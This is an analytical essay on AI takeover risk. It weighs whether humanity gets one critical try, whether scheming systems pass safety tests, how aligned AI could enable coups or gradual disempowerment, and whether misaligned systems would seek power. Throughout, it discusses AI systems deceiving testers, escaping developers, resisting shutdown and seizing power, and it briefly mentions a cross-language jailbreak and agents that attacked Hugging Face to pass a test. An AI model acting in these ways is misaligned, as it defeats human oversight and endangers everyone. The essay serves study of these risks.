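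**Short-term correlation.** The agents don't coordinate, and might even fight each other, but people would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short time. A war or a natural disaster could make seeking power more promising for many agents at once. One agent's open rebellion could also set off others, either because they want a share of what it gains or because they expect a crackdown if the rebellion fails. Cutting off communication between agents doesn't prevent this, so Carlsmith considers this kind of advantage harder to avoid than the coordinated kind.

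A shared cause can make many AI systems far more likely to fail at once. Suppose 100 AI systems run essential services, and people lose control if at least 30 of them seize power in the same week. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so that week, the probability of losing control is less than one in a trillion. If a war raises each system's chance to 40 per cent, the probability is about 98 per cent. That week would be a critical try if people couldn't recover from it. To be able to recover, they would have to keep enough capacity outside the AI systems to regain control after many had failed at once.

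**Long-term correlation.** Agents would disempower humanity if enough of them sought power over a longer period, perhaps months or years. If this correlation existed, it would be more dangerous than the short-term kind, because the agents' timing would hardly need to match. But people would have more time to prevent it. If a second system escapes from its developer six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going. The situation becomes critical only if systems escape faster than people can contain them.

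Carlsmith admits that none of these advantages has to arrive at a definite moment. One system might have a 5 per cent chance of taking over if it tried, its successor 20 per cent and the next 60 per cent. Nobody would know for certain which system was the first critical try, or whether that try had begun. This gradual increase could help if a weak system made a desperate attempt because it expected its developer to replace it, since the attempt would warn people, but a more patient system would give no such warning.

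A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that people could also lose control even if no AI had such an advantage at first. Competition might reward firms and governments for leaving more and more to AI, until they could not or would not stop. The critical try would then be the decision to start the process. Preventing takeover attempts would not prevent this loss of control. Cade gave a similar warning in 1966, that nations would give their machines control to keep up with their rivals.

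Carlsmith also compares AI systems with people. Nobody can take over the world without help, but in many countries a group such as the army could take over the country if all its members tried. Most citizens don't worry much about this. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of their confidence comes from soldiers' good values and how much from other things, such as the difficulty of organising a plot in secret. If it comes mostly from the other things, people would need to know whether those would restrain AI systems too.

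### Does gradual progress give people more attempts?

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that their conclusion depends on a sudden leap in AI capability that they never justify. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent years between the two. Developers used some of that time to correct faults. Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot, responded with jealous anger after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage, but such open hostility later became extremely rare in ChatGPT. Collier grants that the methods that reduced it might not work on much more capable systems.

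The alignment researcher Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the number of attempts doesn't depend on how smooth progress is. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Decades of experience with spacecraft would be very useful, but there would still be only one mission. If a weak AI tried to take over and failed, people would learn something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms also points out that the takeover in the book features an AI that can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost.

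In her answer to Harms, Collier questions whether a superintelligence would necessarily be able to take over. That would depend on the world as well as the system. Biologists have told her that the kind of bioengineering that takeover stories rely on would take many rounds of slow laboratory experiments, however clever the designer. AI might therefore be better than human experts for a long time without being able to defeat humanity, and the outcome would depend on how people used that time. They might, for instance, use weaker AI to strengthen their defences, so that by the time the first system capable of taking over today's world arrived, the world would be too well defended for it to succeed.

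Harms is right that approaching a point of no return gradually doesn't give anybody a second chance once they have passed it. But Collier's answer is that gradual progress postpones that point and provides practice before it. They also use "shot" differently. Harms counts only an attempt to align a system that could win, while Collier also counts attempts to align systems that come close to being dangerous.

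Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already separated these two ideas. In a remark quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he agrees that people have to get the first critical try right but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He adds that Yudkowsky often slides from one claim to the other. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, a defender replied that the question was always whether people would learn *enough*. Showing that they can learn something does not answer that question. Harms agrees, and thinks Yudkowsky would call present work insufficient, not irrelevant.

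Progress could also be continuous but too fast for researchers to learn much from each generation of AI systems. If AI automated AI research, several generations might pass in the time researchers now need to study one.

### Does evidence from safe conditions carry over?

The dispute over gradual progress therefore matters less than it seems. Even a century of gradual progress wouldn't prepare anyone for the critical try if studying systems that can't take over teaches people nothing about systems that can, and people could survive a sudden jump if the same methods work on both.

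Optimists argue that AI systems might behave in much the same way before and after they could take over. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there, because the things it depends on are the same in both places. Some researchers expect AI systems to earn trust as a politician might, by running a town, then a province and only much later a country. Any tendency to deceive people should cause larger and larger failures along the way. To avoid this, the systems would have to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. With many companies running many copies, at least a few ought to get caught.

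Pessimists think that an AI system, unlike other machines, could behave well in tests and badly once more is at stake. Yudkowsky says that lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, since he can work out which sum is worth stealing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar point in the comments on the essay. He says engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy instead of an astronaut because the capsule, unlike an AI system, doesn't try to work out whether it is being tested. An AI system might also be sincere during testing and change its mind later, once it is running a whole research programme and meets arguments that no test included.

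Deception also distorts the evidence researchers can collect. If all schemers above some level of ability hide successfully, researchers can study only the less able ones, which may differ from the rest in important ways.

How much developers can learn from a passed test depends on how often a scheming system would pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think a new system is equally likely to be aligned or scheming, and that an aligned system always passes. If a schemer passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the probability of scheming from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If a schemer passes 99 per cent of the time, the probability stays just below 50 per cent. Repeating the test doesn't help if whatever fooled the developers the first time fools them again. They need a test that fails in different ways, such as one that examines the system's internal computations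 instead of its behaviour.

Smaller changes of setting provide some direct evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares report in their book that companies trained early chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and that in 2024 users could still get around this training more easily by asking in Portuguese. If a rule can fail to carry over from one language to another, honesty may not carry over from a laboratory to a position of real power. But the failure was partial, people noticed it, and it did no lasting damage, as optimists expect of such failures. Collier adds that supervision methods have worked as intended in plenty of other cases.

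Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, takes what seems a sensible middle position in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects work with weaker systems to change the odds substantially. He thinks the size of the change depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time and how closely the systems resemble the stronger ones. MacAskill has asked how anyone can be confident that all such work will fall short, even with help from AI systems close to AGI and extra time gained by containing them.

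Yudkowsky replies that the change from safe experiments to a real superintelligence is bound to be far greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. That is very plausible, but a large change doesn't necessarily affect the thing people rely on. His better argument is that an AI system, unlike a space probe, might have a reason to mislead the people testing it. Nobody has measured how often the systems in question would have such a reason, or how often they would succeed. The evidence therefore doesn't justify near-certainty that alignment will fail or confidence that practice will be enough.

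The milder view, that superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, is enough to support the premise that there will be few further attempts. Collier says she would agree with a book that claimed only this.

### Surviving more than one critical try

Succeeding on the first critical try would not necessarily end the danger. The next, more capable system might also be able to take over, and methods that worked on its predecessor might fail on it. Because a single failure would be permanent, people would have to succeed with each such system.

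It isn't clear which event should count as the first try. Assuming that people will eventually leave most safety work to AI, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay lists three candidates: the whole project of handing over that work, the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those systems go on to build. Marks expects the danger to recur only a limited number of times, until there is either a catastrophe or an AI that can be trusted to manage everything afterward.

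Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries. If there were only one, and people were no more over-optimistic than they usually are about their projects, he would guess a two-thirds chance of success. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of failing at least once is about 56 per cent. He puts the chance of failure on the companies' present course at 80 or 90 per cent, because of racing between companies, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower, because governments might agree on rules that slow AI development. In several of his group's war games, the characters representing mildly superhuman AI systems warned that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the chief executives overruled them. The games are evidence only of what informed players think would happen.

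The total risk depends on how many critical tries there are and how much each success reduces the danger of the next. The figures below are only illustrative. Each row starts with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe on the first critical try and gives the chance of surviving all the tries so far.

| What happens to the risk after each success | Survival after 5 tries | After 20 tries | If the tries never end |
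|---|---|---|---|
| It rises by a tenth of its value | 52% | Less than 0.1% | 0% |
| It stays at 10 per cent | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| It falls by a tenth of its value | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| It halves | 82% | 81% | 81% |

As with a regime that secures itself in stages, the outcome depends on whether the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk halves after each success, the first try carries over half of the total risk, so people should focus on preparing for it. If the risk stays constant, the twentieth try is as dangerous as the first, and limiting the number of tries matters more.

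Someone living through this series would find it hard to tell which row they were in. Five successes in a row have a probability of 82 per cent if the risk is halving and 59 per cent if it is constant. A person who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only about 58 per cent confident, after all five, that the risk is halving. To know whether they were learning or had just been lucky, they would need to understand why each system had behaved well, which again depends on evidence beyond survival alone.

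The number of critical tries is not fixed either. Kokotajlo suggests that very realistic tests could mean that a deployment is no longer a first try, and that layers of safeguards could mean that a failure is no longer critical. People could also stop building more capable systems for a time. If each try carried a 10 per cent risk, facing three tries instead of twenty would raise the chance of survival from 12 to 73 per cent, even if nobody learned anything between tries.

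## Is alignment enough?

Aligned AI is not sufficient for a good future. People could survive every critical try, end up with AI systems that robustly do what their operators want, and still have a bad future. In 2003, Bostrom described one such case, a superintelligence that serves only its builders, and more recent writers have added others in which nobody means any harm.

### Aligned to whom?

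An AI system that reliably obeys its operators will do so even when their goals are bad. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AGI could therefore be dangerous whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned AGI would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it might disempower humanity. An AGI aligned in the narrow technical sense would try to do what its designers or users want, so the few people who control it could dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could safely be trusted with that much power.

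Misuse on this scale, such as a dictator locking in their rule, requires AI that follows orders, so progress on alignment may reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of misuse. Suppose it cuts the chance of a takeover from 40 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2 to 15 per cent. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 42 to 25 per cent. Alignment is well worth having in this example, but most of the remaining risk comes from misuse.

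The clearest case is a coup. Plotters have always needed many people to take part or stand aside, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. The head of an AI company could keep its best systems to himself and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match. An engineer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Researchers began to study AI-enabled coups in detail in 2025.

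The army's systems in the last example are perfectly aligned with the engineer but badly misaligned with the army. If they seized the country for him, his alignment work would have succeeded. A coup also makes an AI takeover easier. The plotter has to give AI systems the means to seize power, and he can hardly ask other people to supervise them, because those people might stop him. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, they would have an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves.

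### Could broader values prevent misuse?

The obvious solution is to align AI with more people than just its operators. If it is aligned with every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter morally, nobody's interests are left out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats any argument that relies only on the definition of alignment. They still object that the methods for giving a model good values work just as well for giving it bad ones.

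In the most common alignment method, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The method doesn't require the raters to be decent. In a variant called constitutional AI, another model rates the answers according to written principles, and its developers acknowledged that this approach makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A small amount of further training can also undo much of a model's safety training.

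How easily someone can make a well-meaning system do harm depends on their access to it. Anyone who can send it messages can try to trick it into breaking its rules. Customers with permission to train it further can overwrite some of its habits. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produces, can change its internal states directly and undo whatever the developer did. Publishing the weights of a benevolent AGI would therefore give everyone the means to make it malevolent.

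Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some methods could still make a takeover less likely without making misuse more likely, partly because alignment comes in degrees. A system whose goals happen to match its operators' current goals is less useful for a long conspiracy than one that adapts whenever their goals change, though it may also become misaligned sooner. To prevent misuse, they recommend making systems harder to tamper with, limiting what any system can do even if its aims are bad, and above all good governance.

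In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also wants AI to be "not merely corrigible" but to have good, reflective values as well. A corrigible AI is willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility and good values can conflict, because a system that refuses bad orders might also refuse a justified correction if its makers got its values slightly wrong. One compromise would be a system that declines to help with a coup but never resists shutdown or retraining. This would stop a plotter who needed its help, unless the plotter could retrain it first.

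### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose control of their future without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and states. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human participation to function. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence may weaken.

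Firms need workers, so workers who can strike or leave have some say in how firms treat them. If AI does the same work more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff lose business to those that don't. Wages then fall, so people matter less as customers, and firms make more of what AI owners or AI-run firms want to buy.

Governments depend on people in much the same way. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce costs it 40 per cent of its income, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If AI does nearly all the work and wages provide only 2 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs it 1 per cent. AI soldiers and officials would remove other reasons to keep citizens content. The citizens might still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear.

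So far, culture has depended on human minds to spread. People sometimes abandon ideas that make them miserable, and groups that hold ruinous ideas tend to shrink. If AI systems wrote most of the stories, news and arguments, and other AI systems chose which ones to pass on, ideas could spread because they held attention or served a company's interests, even if they harmed the people who believed them.

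These changes can reinforce one another. People who lose their jobs may ask the government for help just as it comes to depend on AI companies for revenue, and the companies can use AI to argue against that help. This could happen even if every AI system does what it was asked to do, whether that is cutting a firm's costs, balancing a budget or finding readers for a newspaper.

Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant would help somewhat, because the assistants could warn their users and help them organise. But a displaced worker's assistant would have far less money and computing power behind it than a company's, so even if every assistant served its user faithfully, users who were already powerful would get the most help.

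Depending on people isn't the only thing that makes institutions serve them, however. Norway's state has had large oil revenues for decades without neglecting its citizens, probably because its democracy was already strong when the oil arrived. Laws that give everyone a share in the income from AI might work similarly if people passed them while they still had the power.

The gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of two of them. This matters because a slow loss of influence gives people time to notice and stop. Anyone who thinks they won't has to explain why. The usual explanation is competition, as in Cade's warning about nations that refuse to hand over control.

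### Aligned parts and a harmful whole

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "alignment does not compose". Systems that are each aligned can form a group that isn't, and an aligned group can still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions.

Suppose two rival countries each have an AI adviser that wants exactly what its own government wants. Each country can build a dangerous weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both advisers recommend it. Both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 3, even though neither adviser made a mistake or disobeyed.

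If both advisers cared equally about both countries, they would instead recommend restraint, because the combined benefit is 6 if both hold back, 4 if one builds and 2 if both do. Broad alignment can therefore prevent failures that come from conflicting interests. But advisers with the same aim could still fail to coordinate if they misjudged what the others would do.

The experiments that Großmann cites are suggestive at best. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents that tend to conform can drive a population towards the opposite of each agent's default position. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which identical agents interacted could substantially change their decisions. These researchers define alignment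 in different ways, and Großmann acknowledges that none of them showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

Other harms come from how acceptable actions change their surroundings. If a system sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the system uses those observations to send even more police. An AI might also help hackers who are about to give up on unfamiliar software by explaining its design, interpreting error logs and adapting code. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack possible. AI could also overwhelm a public office by making it easy to submit thousands of comments.

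Großmann's claim that alignment can't be *solved* rests partly on results in computer science. For sufficiently expressive programs, no general procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm, and even for simpler networks some checks take an impractical amount of computation. But these results concern the worst case. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, yet engineers still write reliable flight-control programs by keeping them simple enough to check. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The argument rules out only a guarantee that holds in every situation.

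Großmann also considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every side effect of AI, and replies that nobody can tell in advance which small changes will grow into catastrophes. That is true, but people can reverse some changes after seeing their effects, as when a city reforms its police or an office changes its rules for comments. To threaten the long-run future, a harmful collective has to do something people can't reverse, as the weapons in the example might, or weaken people's ability to reverse anything, as in gradual disempowerment.

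### Would selection keep AI aligned?

In 1863 Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on people, much as people depend on animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model in which families of AI systems compete to be copied. None of the systems considers human welfare, and kinder behaviour spreads only if the families that show it end up with more copies.

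Each copy of a system either spends all its resources on copying itself or uses a fraction *c* of them to perform a service for people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. Helping people in general gives a family of copies no advantage over its rivals, because they also benefit when people prosper. But in each generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure in shared hardware, that hits every copy in a family at once. Alignment slows a family's copying a little in normal times, but it helps the family recover from a shock if people prefer to restore the copies that helped them.

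Let *s* be the probability that people restore an aligned copy after a shock, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a selfish one. Let *h* be a family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If people offer only restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The table uses a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a cost of 10 per cent. These are illustrative values, not estimates.

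| How accurately people restore aligned copies (*s*) | Ability of AI to restore itself (*h*) | Share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even under ideal conditions, only a fifth of behaviour is aligned, and that share falls to zero once AI systems can do a quarter as much for themselves as people can do for them.

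People can do much better by also rewarding good behaviour in normal times. If they judge behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, a reward that adds about 11 per cent to the usual number of new copies is enough to make selection favour full alignment. But judging which systems deserve the reward takes effort, and everybody shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. If people can't judge behaviour accurately, harsh penalties may favour systems that only appear aligned or that evade control. Good behaviour that depended on restrictions can also erode once they end.

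Partial alignment might also not be enough. Suppose an aligned action helps people as much as a selfish one harms them, and AI's influence keeps growing as it outnumbers people. Humanity then eventually declines unless at least half of AI's behaviour is aligned. Every row in the table is well below half. But if AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population also means fewer AI systems, and in the model this prevents AI from driving people to extinction.

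The model shows what follows from its assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. It also represents alignment as a behaviour that varies and spreads, whereas a robustly aligned system would keep its aims as its makers updated it. Selection couldn't change such a system's aims, but other systems could still replace it. If customers preferred systems that devoted nothing to anyone else's welfare, aligned systems might become rare even if they stayed aligned. To prevent this, people would have to keep control over which systems get copied for as long as the competition lasted.

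### What is humanity's interest?

Broad alignment needs a target, and people disagree about what would be good for humanity. Großmann separates three difficulties: deciding what the target should be, finding out what humans actually want, and keeping up as that changes. Deciding is hard because groups want incompatible things. Finding out is hard because people often act against their values, as when they break a diet. Keeping up is hard partly because AI can change the target. If millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may come to approve of giving AI more authority, and a system that checks its conduct against their new opinions will then get a good result.

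One response is to look for a fair procedure for choosing principles rather than a single correct set of values. Großmann objects that people would then have to agree on what is fair. That may be easier than agreeing on values, since the losers of an election often accept the result even though they disagree with the winners' policies. But they accept it partly because they expect another election, and they might be less willing to accept a vote that permanently settled how the galaxy is used.

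*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that human morality is plural and depends on context, so the idea of a universally moral AI makes little sense. Societies have survived with inconsistent values partly because people and institutions act slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. AGI would remove much of that delay, so it could amplify human conflicts even without hostile aims. This is a reason to slow down some decisions even if the AI systems that carry them out are perfectly reliable.

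The interests of beings other than humans may also count. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. Many oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do these things. Designers might create digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it, although the servitude could still be wrong. An AI that did exactly what humanity as a whole wanted might run the slaughterhouses more efficiently, while an AI that gave full weight to chickens' interests might do things that most people would regard as a takeover.

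### Would people aim at the good?

Many people could share control of aligned AI, face no threats, and still miss a near-best future if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, it is a narrow target. But people often hit narrow targets by aiming at them, as carmakers do when they build a car that works. People might reach a near-best future in the same way if they agreed on what is good and wanted to bring it about. The desire Forethought has in mind is to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to differ from what one now believes. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would keep helping them in the same way after learning that something else was better, doesn't have this desire.

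People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Differences in what people ultimately value may matter more as technology lets them pursue those values further. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support hospitals, but with far more advanced technology they might want to create very different kinds of minds.

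Past moral progress is also limited evidence that values will keep improving. People with modern values naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The change may have depended on who won certain wars, or on an industrial economy's need for educated workers, which AGI could end.

Wealth won't necessarily make people altruistic either. One might reasonably expect it to, because people soon run out of things to buy for themselves and so should spend more of each additional million on others. But billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish desires, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival, also have no natural limit.

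Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people will agree on the right moral view and act on it, for reasons that depend partly on what morality is. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them with the help of AI, but those truths could be so strange and demanding that people wouldn't act on them. If morality instead depends on what each person would want after ideal reflection, people would be more willing to act on their conclusions but less likely to reach the same ones. Even two people who agreed to maximise pleasure would have to decide which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

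Self-interest could bring about some of the same results without any such agreement, just as it has made most people richer over the past few centuries. But people who get what they want for themselves might never create the additional happy lives that would make the world much better, or they might create servants whose lives are bad.

### Trade and threats

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A few people who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, which might cost very little. People with different values can also sometimes use the same resources to get what they each want, for instance by creating a society that is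 both blissful and wise.

Trade works badly between groups that want as much as possible of the same thing for incompatible purposes. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to trade. The outcome then depends on how much each group starts with. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who want such unlimited amounts as in the population as a whole. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, such altruists would make up about 1 per cent of this group. With equal shares and no useful bargains, only about 1 per cent of the group's resources would go to the right purpose.

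Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture many of them unless an opponent who does care hands over some galaxies. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Even if nobody carries one out, the people with the best values may lose most of their resources to extortion. A legal system might stop this, but Forethought isn't confident that all sides would agree to one, or that it would last.

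Concentrated power is the other major obstacle. The fewer people who hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values, and the fewer partners there are for trade. A successful coup could block this route to a good future, even if the new ruler was no crueller than average. Democracy doesn't guarantee a good future either, because a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority considers extremely valuable.

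MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential. The arguments about agreement and trade led him to raise that estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. The new estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is still far too low to support the view that alignment secures the future.

### Could truthful advisers solve the rest?

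Someone who thinks alignment is enough can reply that these are problems that intelligence can help solve, and aligned AI would supply plenty of it. Truthful AI advisers could expose plots, warn workers that they were losing influence and find treaties that no human diplomat would think of. They might even settle questions in ethics that humans have not, since even the best human philosophers, in Bostrom's view, can barely do philosophy at all.

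The reply is most convincing where people fail because they are wrong about facts or can't trust one another. Much moral disagreement is about consequences, such as whether legal euthanasia would lead to abuse, and advisers could often resolve it. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible. In the example of the two rival countries, such a contract would let both hold back and get 3 instead of 1. A contract could slow gradual disempowerment in the same way, if competing firms and states signed it while people could still make them.

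Advice does much less good when people understand what they are doing and want to do it anyway. A truthful adviser makes a dictator more effective. A selfish billionaire will ask how to live longer, and the honest answer won't make him generous. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. People might use AI the same way, asking it for the best version of their religion or nationalism but never for reasons to give it up.

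Even an open-minded person may be unable to understand the advice. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought might not convince them in an afternoon, unless they already wanted to defer to their wiser self. Many people would see that wiser self as a stranger. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after endless ethical reflection they would decide they should spend the money on people they don't know, but buy the present anyway.

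Advisers are enough only if people with power want the answer and are free to act on it before anyone makes an irreversible decision. MacAskill calls a society in a position to do this a viatopia. He describes it as a society where the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Aligned AI would make such a society easier to build, but it would also help anyone who wanted to prevent one.

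The advisers would also have to be independent enough to correct one another. If most people consulted copies of one model, and that model had learned a mistaken view of animals or digital minds in training, they might all come to share that view. Their agreement would then be very weak evidence that they were right.

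## Could the future go well without robustly aligned AI?

Alignment isn't sufficient for a good future, but it might be necessary. For misaligned AI to ruin the future, somebody would first have to build AI powerful enough to do so. That AI would have to seek power over people, be able to get it, and gain more by using it against them than by leaving them alone. The world it then made would also have to be worth little. If any of these conditions fails, the future could go well without robust alignment.

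### Would misaligned systems seek power?

People who expect misaligned AI to seek power usually rely on a claim called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of making paperclips both have a reason to acquire them. Both also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since they can't achieve their goals once they are off. Bostrom concluded in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such intermediate goals.

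Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. For example, money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might also pursue some power, but not so much that its success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe depends on AI systems going that far, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show that they would.

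Showing that a system is misaligned also isn't enough to show that it's dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that nothing could outweigh it. The standard examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems. One was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks systems that have learned from nearly every area of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed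 up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also identified the attack as wrong. But their goal was to pass a test, not to rule anyone, so they aren't an example of the extreme misalignment that the argument depends on.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose the agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states, in any of which it can stay forever. The four states have different rewards, and the agent cares mainly about the long run. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, the highest reward is in the room in three-quarters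 of the cases, and in those cases entering the room is best. With 99 states in the room, the figure is 99 per cent. More generally, the theorem shows that for at least half of the shuffles that make any difference, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. "Power" in the theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. He adds that the result is easy to reverse by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, 97 per cent of the shuffles favour Dreamland. A clever agent might see that all those states are much the same as being off. But in that case we can't infer what clever agents want by counting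 states, so the original argument fails too.

His remaining objection is that training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random. Suppose someone would rather help an old woman across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those four options would rank a crime first, but it doesn't follow that this person nearly became a criminal.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives a more positive reason for optimism. It argues that training an AI is more like raising a child than like evolution, the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares make. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. A child whose whole culture considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to agree. The paper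 also says that the worst behaviour of present chatbots, such as blackmail and antisemitism, is rare and recognisably human. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. Human-like motives are also only mildly reassuring, since, as a commenter points out, a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

Thorstad's objections work well against the theorem. They don't show that AI systems won't seek power for some other reason, and he doesn't claim that they do. In his bank example, he leaves the bank alone because he cares about others. An AI system that left humanity in charge for that reason would already be aligned in the respect that matters most. So these objections mainly reduce how reliably AI systems must be aligned. Developers would have to give systems a dependable aversion to disempowering people, but not a perfect grasp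 of human values. The future would stop depending on alignment only if systems without that aversion also had no use for great power, perhaps because their only goal was to finish their current task.

### Could they get the means?

A power-seeking AI system might still not gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. In Narayanan's slides about the essay, language models are an invention and an AI code editor is a product. Adoption starts with individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. Firms have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and they move most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system could therefore pass every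 exam and still not run anything important for years. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can keep under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

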